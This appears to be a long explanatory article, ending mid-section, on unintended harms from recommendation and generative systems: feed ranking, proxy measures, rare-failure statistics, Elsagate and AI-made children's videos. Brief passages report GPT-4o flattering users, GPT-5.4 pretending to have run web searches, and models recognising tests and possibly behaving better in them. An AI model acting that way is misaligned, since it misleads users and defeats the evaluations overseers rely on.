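# Unintended harmful outputs of large-scale recommendation and generation systems

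## What is an unintended harmful output, and how do these systems decide what to show or make?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos, products and advertisements for each user. A generative system produces new items, and the term covers everything from a short script that fills in a template to the large language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Both now reach a large share of the world's population. Meta (2026) counted 3.60 billion people using its apps, which include Facebook and Instagram, on an average day in June 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. At this scale, no staff could review everything the systems show or write before it reaches someone.

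An unintended harmful output is a harmful item, or a harmful pattern of items, that a system produced or promoted without its builders choosing that result. A chatbot's answer that encourages an ill person to stop taking medication would be a harmful item. A harmful pattern, such as a teenager's feed filling up with dieting videos over a month, is harder to see because each video may be harmless on its own.

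Researchers have mostly studied recommendation and generation systems separately, but some consider them together. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles on social media, online shops, navigation services and generative AI, which they grouped together because all of them suggest items or solutions in response to people's preferences or requests. They describe the effects on behaviour as "long-lasting and often unintended", with examples ranging from political radicalisation to higher carbon emissions. They also warn that the studies often contradict one another.

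### Misuse, faults and accepted harm

Unintended harmful outputs differ from deliberate misuse, in which a person wants the harmful output. For example, someone might coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, and the developer's task is to make the chatbot refuse. Developers have designed much of their testing around such people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the safety tests that could block a launch as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". Unintended harmful outputs can occur without a malicious user, though malicious users can exploit the same weaknesses, for instance by writing posts that a ranking system is sure to favour.

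Ordinary software faults also fall outside the subject. In a fault, the program departs from what its engineers specified. For example, someone mistypes a condition, a filter stops working, and banned posts appear until an engineer corrects the code. The systems covered here usually work as specified. A feed that correctly ranks posts by predicted clicks may still promote something vile, even though the code contains no error to fix.

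The remaining boundary, between unintended harm and harm that a company foresaw and accepted, is disputed. A company that knows a feature injures some of its users and keeps it for the revenue has made a choice, but a company may also be only partly aware of a risk. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company had not wanted this and began withdrawing the update within days. Yet its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and a few expert testers had reported before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers went ahead because users in a small trial liked the new version. The release could reasonably be called either an accident or a gamble.

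The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, and it names the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026) explain. A platform that has written such an assessment can hardly claim later that it never considered the danger. The most workable rule is probably to call a harm unintended until the company understands that particular harm and decides to leave the system as it is.

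### One user opens one feed

When a user opens the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, the system chooses which posts to show in four steps. X has published much of the code behind this feed, and Bekavac and Mayer traced the path of a post through the 2025 release.

1. **Gathering candidates.** The software collects some 1,700 posts. Part of them come from accounts that the user follows. The rest come from accounts she does not follow, and the software finds those through models of users' interests and interactions, merging about 35 different sources.
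2. **Predicting reactions.** For each candidate, a machine-learning model estimates how likely she is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. Recorded actions of this kind go by the name of engagement. The software then combines the estimates, each with its own weight, into a ranking score, the number by which it orders the candidates for this one user.
3. **Filtering.** Some filters run before the scoring and some after it. They remove duplicates, posts that she has already seen, posts older than 48 hours and posts that carry a warning flag.
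4. **Assembling the feed.** The software puts the surviving posts in order and places advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow among them.

These figures come from the 2025 code. X released a new version in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Large recommenders commonly separate gathering from scoring because a platform holds too many items to run a computationally intensive prediction on every one. A method that needs less computation first cuts them down to a shortlist.

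Once the user taps the screen, the system assembles the feed without an editor. Engineers chose which reactions to predict and how to weight them, and the model learned from the past behaviour of millions of users. The post at the top of the feed results from both. Apart from the safety filters, none of the four steps measures whether a post is true or whether the user will be glad to have read it. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts in time order, without using these predictions.

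### From a template to a language model

The simplest generative system is a script that fills a gap in a sentence with words from a list. A mug seller might write "I'd rather be ___ in ___" and give the script 500 verbs and 200 places, which it combines into 100,000 slogans in a moment. If the seller prints a mug only when somebody orders it, listing all 100,000 for sale costs almost nothing, but reading them first would take weeks. The seller wrote the sentence and supplied the lists, but has never seen most of the combinations. In 2013, a script of this type, built on the slogan "Keep Calm and", put T-shirts with violent messages on sale.

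A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, given all the text so far. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers shape these probabilities in three stages.

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. The pretrained model can plausibly continue almost any text, including insults, quack remedies and conspiracy theories, because people have written plenty of those.

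In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of ideal responses written by humans or existing models, until it answers questions like an assistant.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. As OpenAI describes it, developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Several kinds of rating, or reward signals, are used, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weight shapes how the finished chatbot behaves. OpenAI concedes that choosing the signals is difficult and that each "has its quirks".

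Developers raise and lower the probabilities of a chatbot's possible outputs on a sample of prompts, and hope the effect carries over to prompts they never tried. No one specifies what it must reply to a given question. Because the software usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, the same question can also get a sound answer one time and a bad one the next.

Recommendation and generation are becoming harder to separate. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was working on "merging LLMs [large language models] with the recommendation systems" of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. He expected users would soon open an app that could show them good content "or even generate great personalized content". Six months later, Meta (2026) said the technical reason was that language models add an understanding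 of what a post is about and why people find it compelling, which a record of clicks lacks.

YouTube's engineers show in *PLUM* (2025) how such a merger can work. They give every video a short code, a "semantic ID", whose parts reflect the video's content, and train a language model to continue a user's viewing history with the code of a video to recommend, much as a chatbot continues a sentence. In their experiments, the model gathered better candidates than the heavily optimised system already in use. Snapchat uses a similar system for short videos, according to *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026). In both designs the language model gathers the candidates, so anything it learned in pretraining can influence which posts reach the shortlist.

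### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

The designers of a feed want it to show posts that people value. Engineers can't log value directly, so they have the system maximise what they can log, such as likes, replies and minutes watched. A measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers want is called a proxy measure. Chatbot developers rely on proxies just as heavily. A thumbs-up is a proxy for a good answer, and OpenAI describes its own test sets as "a proxy for how useful our model is".

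Proxies tend to fail when systems optimize for them. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A call centre manager, for example, wants customers' problems solved but measures calls per hour, because calls are easy to count and better agents tend to finish sooner. When the manager ties bonuses to this count, agents discover that the quickest way to finish a difficult call is to transfer it or hang up. They then handle more calls per hour but solve fewer problems, even though nobody decided to treat customers worse.

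In that story people adapt to the measure, as video makers adapt to a ranking system, but a proxy can go wrong even when nobody adapts to it. Suppose that each post's ranking score equals its real value to the user plus or minus some error. Among 1,700 candidates, the top posts rank highly partly because of their value and partly because of large errors in their favour. The more candidates the software chooses from, the larger the top post's error is likely to be. So the score overstates the value of the very posts that people end up seeing. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, since it makes highly rated responses more likely even when the rater was fooled.

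Proxies still have value. OpenAI notes, for example, that a thumbs-down usually means something did go wrong. Problems arise when the proxy differs from the goal, and a system that optimises hard for the proxy will keep finding cases where it does.

### Rare failures at scale

Imagine a chatbot that gives one harmful answer per million conversations. By the standards of most products that is an excellent record. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users has one conversation a week, the chatbot gives

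1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,200

harmful answers every week, or more than 60,000 a year. The same failure rate in a feed, with one opening a day by each of Meta's 3.60 billion daily users, would come to 3,600 harmful feeds a day.

The failure rate above is invented, but at least one real failure is far more common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often the company's models misbehave in real ChatGPT traffic. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which they call calculator hacking. This happened at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, about 350 times the invented rate. It is a minor deception, and we shouldn't assume that serious failures are equally common.

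A test before release would probably miss a one-in-a-million failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If every conversation has the same probability *p* of going wrong, the probability of at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million failure and 5,000 test conversations, that probability is about 0.5%.

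| Failure rate | Harmful answers a week in 1.2 billion conversations | Chance that 5,000 tests show at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 0.05% |

So the test would miss the one-in-a-million failure 199 times out of 200. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need about three million test conversations and a reliable way to spot the failure.

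Even if a system produces no harmful answers in 5,000 tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Across 1.2 billion conversations a week, that rate would mean about 720,000 harmful answers.

Larger tests catch more failures but can still miss rare ones. Williams and colleagues tested new models on very large samples by taking real conversations from an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. Their whole study drew on about 1.3 million conversations, but they warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it is just under 10 per cent.

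All these calculations assume that test conversations resemble real ones, but those in traditional tests often do not. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real traffic, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of the real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave better in tests than in real use, and asking more of the same artificial questions would not reveal that.

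Statisticians can estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to failures that ordinary testing would probably miss. If each test has probability *p* of failure, *N* tests produce *N* × *p* failures on average, which for 5,000 tests and a one-in-a-million failure is 0.005. The paper's method therefore works in stages. It keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme responses, generates variations on them, keeps the variations with the most extreme responses, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities from each stage gives the probability of the failure. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million, and each stage needs only a modest number of tests.

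Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often twelve models produce excessively long outputs, in some cases from as few as 200 queries. However, the prompts are artificial strings, which the researchers assemble from random numbers and the vocabulary of another language model. They therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models under equal conditions, and say that these are not estimates of how often users will encounter the behaviour.

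## How can a system publish something that nobody chose?

In 2013 shoppers discovered that Solid Gold Bomb, a company that sold T-shirts through Amazon's British site, was offering shirts with the slogans "Keep Calm and Rape Off" and "Keep Calm and Knife Her", variations on the wartime poster "Keep Calm and Carry On". According to Popular Science's *“Keep Calm And Rape,” Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts*, a program had combined the start of the slogan with words from a list and posted the designs for sale. No designer had thought up the slogans, and the company printed a shirt only when somebody ordered one.

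Boing Boing's *How an algorithm came up with Amazon's KEEP CALM AND RAPE* includes Pete Ashton's guess at how the program worked. He thought it wrote "Keep Calm and", picked any verb from a long list, and finished with a short word such as "off", "them" or "us". It would then have laid the words out like the poster, made a picture of a shirt, submitted it to Amazon with a stock description, and started again. When Ashton wrote this, Solid Gold Bomb had 529,493 items of clothing on Amazon.

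The company's founder, Michael Fowler, gave an account that mostly fits the guess. He had cut a list of 202,000 words to around 1,100, then cut it for length to slightly more than 700 so that the shirts would look like the original poster. Counting all the styles, colours and sizes, there were millions of possible products. Fowler acknowledged that some words were offensive in themselves and that others became offensive in combination. In his apology, which a reader quoted beneath Boing Boing's article, he called the shirts "a computer error of my creation", though strictly speaking the program did what he had set it up to do with the words he supplied.

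### What it costs to look

A smaller version of the program shows how the offensive shirts arise. With 500 verbs and five endings, it makes 500 × 5 = 2,500 slogans. If ten of the verbs are violent, 10 × 5 = 50 of those slogans are offensive, without anyone thinking of them. If the seller offers each slogan in 200 combinations of style, colour and size, Amazon receives 500,000 listings, 10,000 of them offensive.

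Ashton pointed out that the design, the submission and Amazon's hosting were all free. As with the mug slogans, the expensive part is reading the program's output. A checker who earns $12 an hour and needs three seconds per item would cost one cent per item.

| What the checker reads | Items | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verbs and endings | 505 | 25 minutes | $5 |
| The slogans | 2,500 | 2 hours | $25 |
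| The listings | 500,000 | 417 hours | $5,000 |

Suppose also that one listing in a thousand sells a single shirt, at a profit of $5. The average listing then earns half a cent, half of what it would cost to have someone look at it. A business like this makes money only if nobody looks at the finished products. According to Popular Science, the real companies don't need a program that reliably produces good designs, only one that occasionally produces something that sells.

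However, the seller could have checked the words instead of every listing. Each word added to a list creates many new listings but only one more word to check, so reading all 505 words would cost $5. That would catch "rape" and "knife". It might miss "hit", which is harmless before "it" and violent before "her", but reading all the slogans would cost only another $20 or so. At three seconds a word, Fowler could have read his final list of about 700 words in 35 minutes. He did shorten the list, but he chose which words to cut by their length, so the short violent words stayed.

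The scale of the catalogue is a better excuse for Amazon than for Fowler. Amazon never saw the word list. It received half a million finished listings from this seller, alongside those of all its other sellers, and could find the offensive ones only by going through the products. One Boing Boing reader noticed that half a million near-identical shirts also make it harder for customers to find anything else. Ashton had left out this problem, and much of the harm falls on other sellers.

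### Keywords and nursery rhymes

James Bridle's *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017), an essay about YouTube videos for very young children, uses the T-shirts as a simple precedent. Bridle, a writer and artist, thought it quite possible that nobody ever printed or wore one of the shirts. The videos worried Bridle far more, because toddlers were certainly watching them.

Much of what Bridle found was merely odd. In "surprise egg" videos, a pair of hands unwraps chocolate eggs with toys inside, often at great length. YouTube held at least 17 million versions of the nursery rhyme "Finger Family". When a theme like these became popular, uploaders added its name to their titles, next to the names of other popular themes, hoping their videos would appear in search results, the sidebar and the "up next" slot that plays automatically. One title begins "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs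 Kids Learn Colors".

The pictures were as jumbled as the titles. In that video, the heads and bodies of characters from Disney's *Aladdin* swap places while the Finger Family song plays. A girl from *Despicable Me* cries whenever a head lands on the wrong body and cheers when it lands on the right one. Bridle supposed that each ingredient began as something harmless that made enough children laugh to rise in the rankings, and that other uploaders then copied it and mixed it with the rest.

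Some channels apparently did this with software. Videogyan, with almost five million subscribers, assembled stock animations, audio tracks and keywords into several videos a week. Bounce Patrol, an Australian group, did it with professional actors, who performed one Finger Family song after another about farm animals, safari animals, superheroes and Halloween. Bridle commented that a human creator has to "end up impersonating the machine", and in a later talk compared such performers to a desperate improviser taking suggestions from a million screaming toddlers.

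Bridle also argued that YouTube separates a brand from its source. Parents who put on *Peppa Pig* on television can rely on the producers and broadcaster to have checked the episode. On YouTube, official episodes, pirated copies and imitations appear side by side under the same name, so a parent who trusts the name may well play an imitation. In the official story about the dentist, a kindly dentist reassures Peppa, but when Bridle searched for "peppa pig dentist", the first page of results included an imitation in which she is "basically tortured".

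Bridle concluded from all this that "the scale and logic of the system is complicit in these outputs". The argument is plausible because anyone can upload a video for free, uploaders copy whatever ranks well, and there are too many videos for staff to watch. Some frightening combinations will therefore reach toddlers even if nobody wants to frighten them, just as Fowler's lists produced some violent slogans.

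### What Bridle could not establish

It is much less clear how the disturbing videos were made. Bridle took the title of the *Aladdin* video as proof that the video was automated. But Bounce Patrol's videos had human actors and very similar titles, so a title stuffed with keywords shows only that the uploader wanted to rank well. Bridle conceded elsewhere in the essay that it was impossible to tell where automation started and ended.

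The size of the audience is uncertain too. Bridle warned that bots made, watched and commented on many of the videos, which would inflate the view counts. The channel behind the *Aladdin* video had only 170 subscribers. Bridle reasonably argued that thousands of similar channels add up, but the essay contains no estimate of the total.

Some of the worst videos were plainly deliberate. Films of Peppa eating her father or drinking bleach formed a subculture, and many were obvious parodies. Bridle accepted in the essay's closing pages, which The American Conservative's *The Internet As Monster* quotes, that a "significant number" of the wilder examples were trolling, but thought that trolling could not explain so much grotesque material. Bridle wrote "I don't know which camp it belongs to" about one video that began as a parody and then slid into the usual repetitions.

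Another motive was money. Uploaders earned a share of the advertising revenue from their videos, so even people who didn't want to upset children had a reason to copy whatever children clicked on. Bridle believed that most makers of the imitations were not really trying to harm anyone. That guess is probably fair for many of them, but the essay offers no evidence of how many were trolls, opportunists or automated channels.

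Bridle's argument is weakest on how common these videos were. YouTube had told reporters that they were extremely rare on its children's app and that it removed them quickly. Bridle thought the number of news stories and complaints from parents refuted this, but at YouTube's size, even a very low rate would produce plenty of complaints. Many of the examples were also mild, as the kottke.org blog post *Something is wrong on the internet* observed. The post also reminded readers how dark Grimm's fairy tales are.

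Most of these objections don't refute Bridle's claim about ranking. If trolls had made all the disturbing videos on purpose, the videos would count as misuse, but YouTube's software would still have placed them on the first page of results for a toddler's favourite cartoon, which nobody at YouTube wanted. Bridle had little more than suggestive examples for the separate claim that automated production made the videos disturbing.

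### How often a toddler might meet one

Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, tried to count these videos rather than rely on anecdotes. They started with two main sets of search terms. One came from videos posted in a Reddit forum about "Elsagate", the popular name for the scandal over these videos, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. The other came from a Reddit list of ordinary cartoons. From the videos they found, they followed YouTube's top ten recommendations for up to three steps. They did the same from random and popular videos, and collected about 845,000 recommended videos in total.

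Two of the researchers and one of 76 students then labelled each of about 5,000 videos. Dropping those on which all three disagreed left 4,797, of which 929 were "disturbing". That label covered anything made for children aged one to five that would earn more than the mildest film rating, so it included injections, screams and children hitting each other as well as sexual content, but not Tom hitting Jerry. The labellers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

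Next, the researchers used these videos to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It used each video's title, tags, thumbnail, length and statistics such as likes, but not the footage itself. With four labels, it was right only 64 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore merged the labels into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", which raised accuracy to 84.3 per cent, and ran the classifier on the whole collection.

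| Collection | Videos | Flagged as inappropriate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsagate-related | 233,337 | 2,447 | 1.05% |
| Other children's videos | 154,957 | 695 | 0.45% |
| Random | 481,907 | 3,487 | 0.72% |
| Popular | 10,974 | 27 | 0.25% |

The first two shares are the proportions of videos that the classifier flagged, though Papadamou and colleagues report them, rounded to 1.1 and 0.5 per cent, as the proportions that are inappropriate for toddlers. The classifier was wrong about roughly one test video in six, and errors at that rate could easily outweigh a share of one in a hundred. The merged category also includes adult videos not made for children, which may be why random videos have a higher share than children's cartoons.

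To estimate what a child would come across, the researchers simulated a toddler who clicks at random. The program searched for a term, opened one of the top ten results, then opened one of the recommended videos, and continued this way for ten steps. It repeated this 100 times for each search term. When the terms came from the Elsagate list, with all inappropriate words removed, 3.5 per cent of the runs included at least one video that the classifier flagged, compared with 1.3 per cent for the other children's terms.

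Most of the flagged videos turned up at the start of a walk, soon after the search, so the recommendations did not usually lead the simulated toddler deeper into such material. In the Elsagate-related collection, 0.6 per cent of the recommendations attached to an appropriate video pointed to an inappropriate one, compared with about 3 per cent of those attached to an inappropriate video. On this evidence, search results and copied keywords did more to bring toddlers to disturbing videos than long chains of recommendations did.

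The researchers also checked the classifier's decisions during the walks by hand, and the results suggest that their figures are too low. Of the 338 videos it had flagged, 286 (84.6 per cent) were disturbing. In a sample of 300 from the 176,619 it had passed, about five (1.6 per cent) were disturbing. That rate implies about 2,800 missed videos, ten times as many as the classifier caught, though Papadamou and colleagues treat the error as small. If the missed videos were spread evenly over the walks, about one walk in six would have contained one. With only about five disturbing videos in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 4 per cent, but even at 0.5 per cent the classifier would have missed more disturbing videos than it found.

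The researchers write in their summary that young children who browse at random are "likely" to encounter disturbing videos. A 1.3 or 3.5 per cent chance on a single walk is hardly likely, but at the lower rate, a child who took one walk every day for a year would have a 99 per cent chance of encountering at least one flagged video, and would see about five on average. Real toddlers go for bright thumbnails and familiar characters rather than clicking at random, and the makers of disturbing videos also used these.

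Papadamou and colleagues describe the uploaders as unscrupulous and possibly motivated by money. They found that disturbing videos carried the same tags and cartoon names as suitable ones, often with an innocent thumbnail. An uploader trying to trick parents would do this, but so would one who copied popular keywords without thinking. The study did not examine how the videos were made, so it does not show how many were automated.

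### YouTube's responses up to 2021

In response to the scandal, YouTube removed 150,000 videos and several hundred channels, Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay recalled in an interview for *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026). But by May 2019, only 20.5 per cent of the videos that Papadamou's team had labelled disturbing were offline, and the videos with that label were on average two and a half years old.

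In June 2019 the New York Times reported that YouTube's recommendations had been gathering innocent family videos of children for viewers with a sexual interest in children. YouTube limited recommendations on videos it judged to put children at risk, but would not turn them off for all videos of children. It said that recommendations were its biggest source of traffic and that turning them off would hurt creators who depended on those clicks.

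Later that year the company settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission and the New York Attorney General over children's data. YouTube announced it would treat anyone watching children's content as a child, whatever their age, and would stop showing personalised advertisements on that content. It also asked uploaders to declare which videos were "made for kids". A video with that label loses personalised advertising, comments and several other features, so an uploader who makes cartoons for money has a reason not to declare them.

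*YouTubers Not madeForKids* (Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues, 2022) went back to the labelled videos in mid-2021 and found that 25 per cent of channels with only suitable videos had declared themselves made for kids, compared with 3 per cent of channels that had posted a disturbing one. YouTube also uses software to correct wrong declarations, but apparently it had not changed many of these.

Gkolemi and colleagues also found that 58.8 per cent of the 929 disturbing videos were still available, and that YouTube had terminated 28.5 per cent of the channels behind them. They took this as a sign of inaction, which it partly is. But the researchers' definition of disturbing was stricter than YouTube's rules, and a cartoon with a frightening injection scene may break none of them. The removal figures are also slightly unreliable. The 2019 study counted almost 10 per cent of the suitable videos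 as gone, while the later one found nearly all of them online.

### AI-generated videos in 2026

In 2017, uploaders still needed stock animations or actors. Now they can describe a cartoon and have generative AI produce it. In February 2026, the New York Times published a review of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended to young children, syndicated in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*. Over several weeks, reporters played videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms Rachel, then scrolled for 15 minutes at a time through Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos. They found many bizarre AI-generated clips that claimed to teach toddlers the alphabet or the names of animals. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg.

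The review's most widely repeated figure is that more than 40 per cent of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. It comes from a single 15-minute session that followed CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus". In a July panel discussion, Brookings' *Behind the Screen* (2026), Franz cited it as the share of recommendations that follow popular preschool shows in general, but one session can't support that claim. The review does establish that the recommender served AI-generated videos to a viewer who had shown interest only in ordinary children's programmes.

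The economics of AI-made children's videos resemble those of Solid Gold Bomb's T-shirts. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies young children's use of YouTube, told the panel about online tutorials on making money from "faceless" children's videos, in which the creator never appears. The advice was to make the videos in bulk with AI, because something was bound to catch on. Franz said that some AI channels put out thousands of videos a month, while a traditional animation studio might manage a few. Radesky added that the low-quality videos crowd out better ones, much as the T-shirts cluttered Amazon.

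The videos also combine popular themes, as they did in 2017. The egg in the "Old MacDonald" video that Radesky showed the panel is a surprise egg of the kind Bridle described. Another clip mixed animals and the alphabet with the Olympics, which were in the news. Radesky explained that creators do this because a video with several popular themes is more likely to appear in people's feeds.

We know a little more about the makers than Bridle did, though most of the channels the Times examined were anonymous. One creator who agreed to an interview, Syeda Jaria Hassan, is a former Montessori school teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, who now makes AI videos for children full-time. Asked whether the visual effects might distract children, she replied that children's television channels rely on them too. Hassan has a defensible purpose and chooses what to publish, unlike a troll or an unattended script.

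Nobody has measured how much harm these videos do. Radesky told the Times that they are meaningless devices for capturing attention and, at worst, could overload a child's mind. Other developmental psychologists worried that children would find it harder to tell real footage from fake. These are informed opinions, and the Times acknowledged that there are few studies of how even ordinary short videos affect young children. Radesky cited research that links high-quality educational programmes to better language skills and low-quality ones to problems with sleep and behaviour, but these links may partly reflect differences between families.

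In response to examples the Times sent, YouTube suspended five channels from its Partner Program, through which creators earn advertising revenue, and blocked them from YouTube Kids, its app for children. It also removed three realistic AI videos from the app. YouTube requires creators to disclose AI content that viewers could mistake for real people, places or events, but the Times found that many did not. Animated AI videos for children, such as one of a horse with arms, did not need a label.

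In April 2026 more than 200 organisations and experts signed an open letter organised by Fairplay. Gioino reported that they asked YouTube to label all AI-generated content, ban it from YouTube Kids and from "made for kids" videos on the main site, and stop recommending it to anyone under 18. They also wanted a switch for parents to turn it off, and an end to investment in AI-generated content for children. Google's AI fund had backed Animaj, a studio that makes such content. According to Android Authority, the signatories called the videos part of an "uncontrolled experiment" on children.

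YouTube replied that it already limited AI-generated content in YouTube Kids to a small set of high-quality channels, and that it was developing AI labels for the app. It also said that the 15 channels the Times had named were not on YouTube Kids. This answers only part of the complaint, because the Times had looked mainly at Shorts on the main site. YouTube advises parents to use the Kids app for children under 13 who watch alone, but many toddlers watch on a parent's account. Franz objected that the company was removing whichever channels the press wrote about, even though the purge after Elsagate had shown that it could act on a much larger scale.

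The company has since taken several further steps, few of them specific to children:

- **Labels.** In May 2026 YouTube began to detect realistic AI footage and label it automatically when the creator had not. For animated videos, the disclosure appears only in the expanded description, where a toddler will certainly not read it and a busy parent probably won't.
- **Terminations.** Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported in June that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views. It was also testing surveys that ask viewers to identify low-quality AI videos. Human creators who never show their faces complained that the crackdown penalised them too.
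- **Payment rules.** In July YouTube spelled out which videos cannot earn money. As Tubefilter (2026) explained, they include generic or repetitive videos, off-putting ones, and those in which an AI persona discusses a sensitive topic. The company stressed that it had only clarified an existing policy.
- **Parental controls.** YouTube lets parents set a daily time limit for Shorts, and a limit of zero turns the feed off.

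The payment rules come closest to addressing the cause, since they remove the reward for publishing in bulk. They apply whether or not a creator used AI, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*. But YouTube can withhold the money only after it identifies a channel as repetitive, and by then children may have watched its videos for months. A channel that loses its income can also stay online. In November, Oisin's *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (2026) could offer parents and other viewers only partial remedies, such as cutting down on Shorts or paying for YouTube Premium to avoid AI-generated advertisements.

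## Why does ranking by predicted engagement promote posts that people say they do not want?

The people who uploaded children's videos had to guess what YouTube's ranking rewarded. On X anyone can look it up, because the company has published the formula behind its "For You" feed. The ranking score is the sum of the predicted probabilities of the user's reactions, each multiplied by a weight:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

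If p₁ is the probability that the user likes the post, w₁ is the number of points a like is worth. In the code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a like was worth 0.5 points, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Social Media Today also listed 75 points for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and 0.005 for watching at least half of a video.

Suppose the software is ranking two posts for one user. Post A is a slogan that people like and repost without comment, while post B is a question that some people answer.

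| Reaction | Weight (2023) | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
| **Score** | | | **0.335** | | **0.440** |

Post B ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like post A. In August 2026, X published new weights that give a reply only 5.0 points. If the other two weights stay the same, post A scores 0.250 and post B scores 0.185, so post A ranks first. The order flips for the same posts and user once the reply weight falls below 8.25.

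A predicted reply adds the same amount to a post's score whether the user would write "thank you" or "you should be ashamed". A post that insults a political party can get reposts from people who agree with it and replies from people who are furious, and both raise its score.

Some reactions lower a post's score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* supports the high weight that the 2023 formula gave to negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet", because it lets users teach the system what they don't want. The article also supports the formula's apparent decision to ignore whether a user pauses over a post while scrolling, and argues that rewarding such pauses would promote "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". PPC Land reported that the version X released in January 2026 does predict how long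 a user will dwell on a post, as well as how likely she is to block, mute or report its author.

### Which other weights changed

The January release contained the formula but not the weights. X added the weights on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") (Antipov, 2026). The list in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) confirms that likes and reposts kept their 2023 weights of 0.5 and 1. Replying to a post, quoting it or sending it in a private message is worth 5 points, following the author is worth 4, and copying the link is worth 20.

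So it was fair to hold the like and repost weights fixed in the example, but the full score includes other reactions besides likes, reposts and replies. A 1 per cent chance that the user copies post A's link would add 0.20 points, nearly as much as those three reactions combined.

Negative reactions matter even more. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code with the help of an AI model, puts the August weight for "not interested" at −43.2. At that weight, post A loses its lead over post B if the user is 0.15 percentage points more likely to click "not interested" on A.

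X has continued to adjust the weights. By December, on Mick's reading, "not interested" had a weight of −55.72 and a like had a weight of 0.708. The penalty had become harsher in points, as Mick says, but weaker relative to likes, since one "not interested" cancelled about 86 likes in August and about 79 in December. Mick's list has no current weight for reposts or ordinary replies, so we can't tell from it which of the two posts would rank first now.

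### What 806 users said about their feeds

The formula allows unwanted posts to rank highly, but only evidence from users can show whether they do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports such evidence, collected in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its code. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for them. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown.

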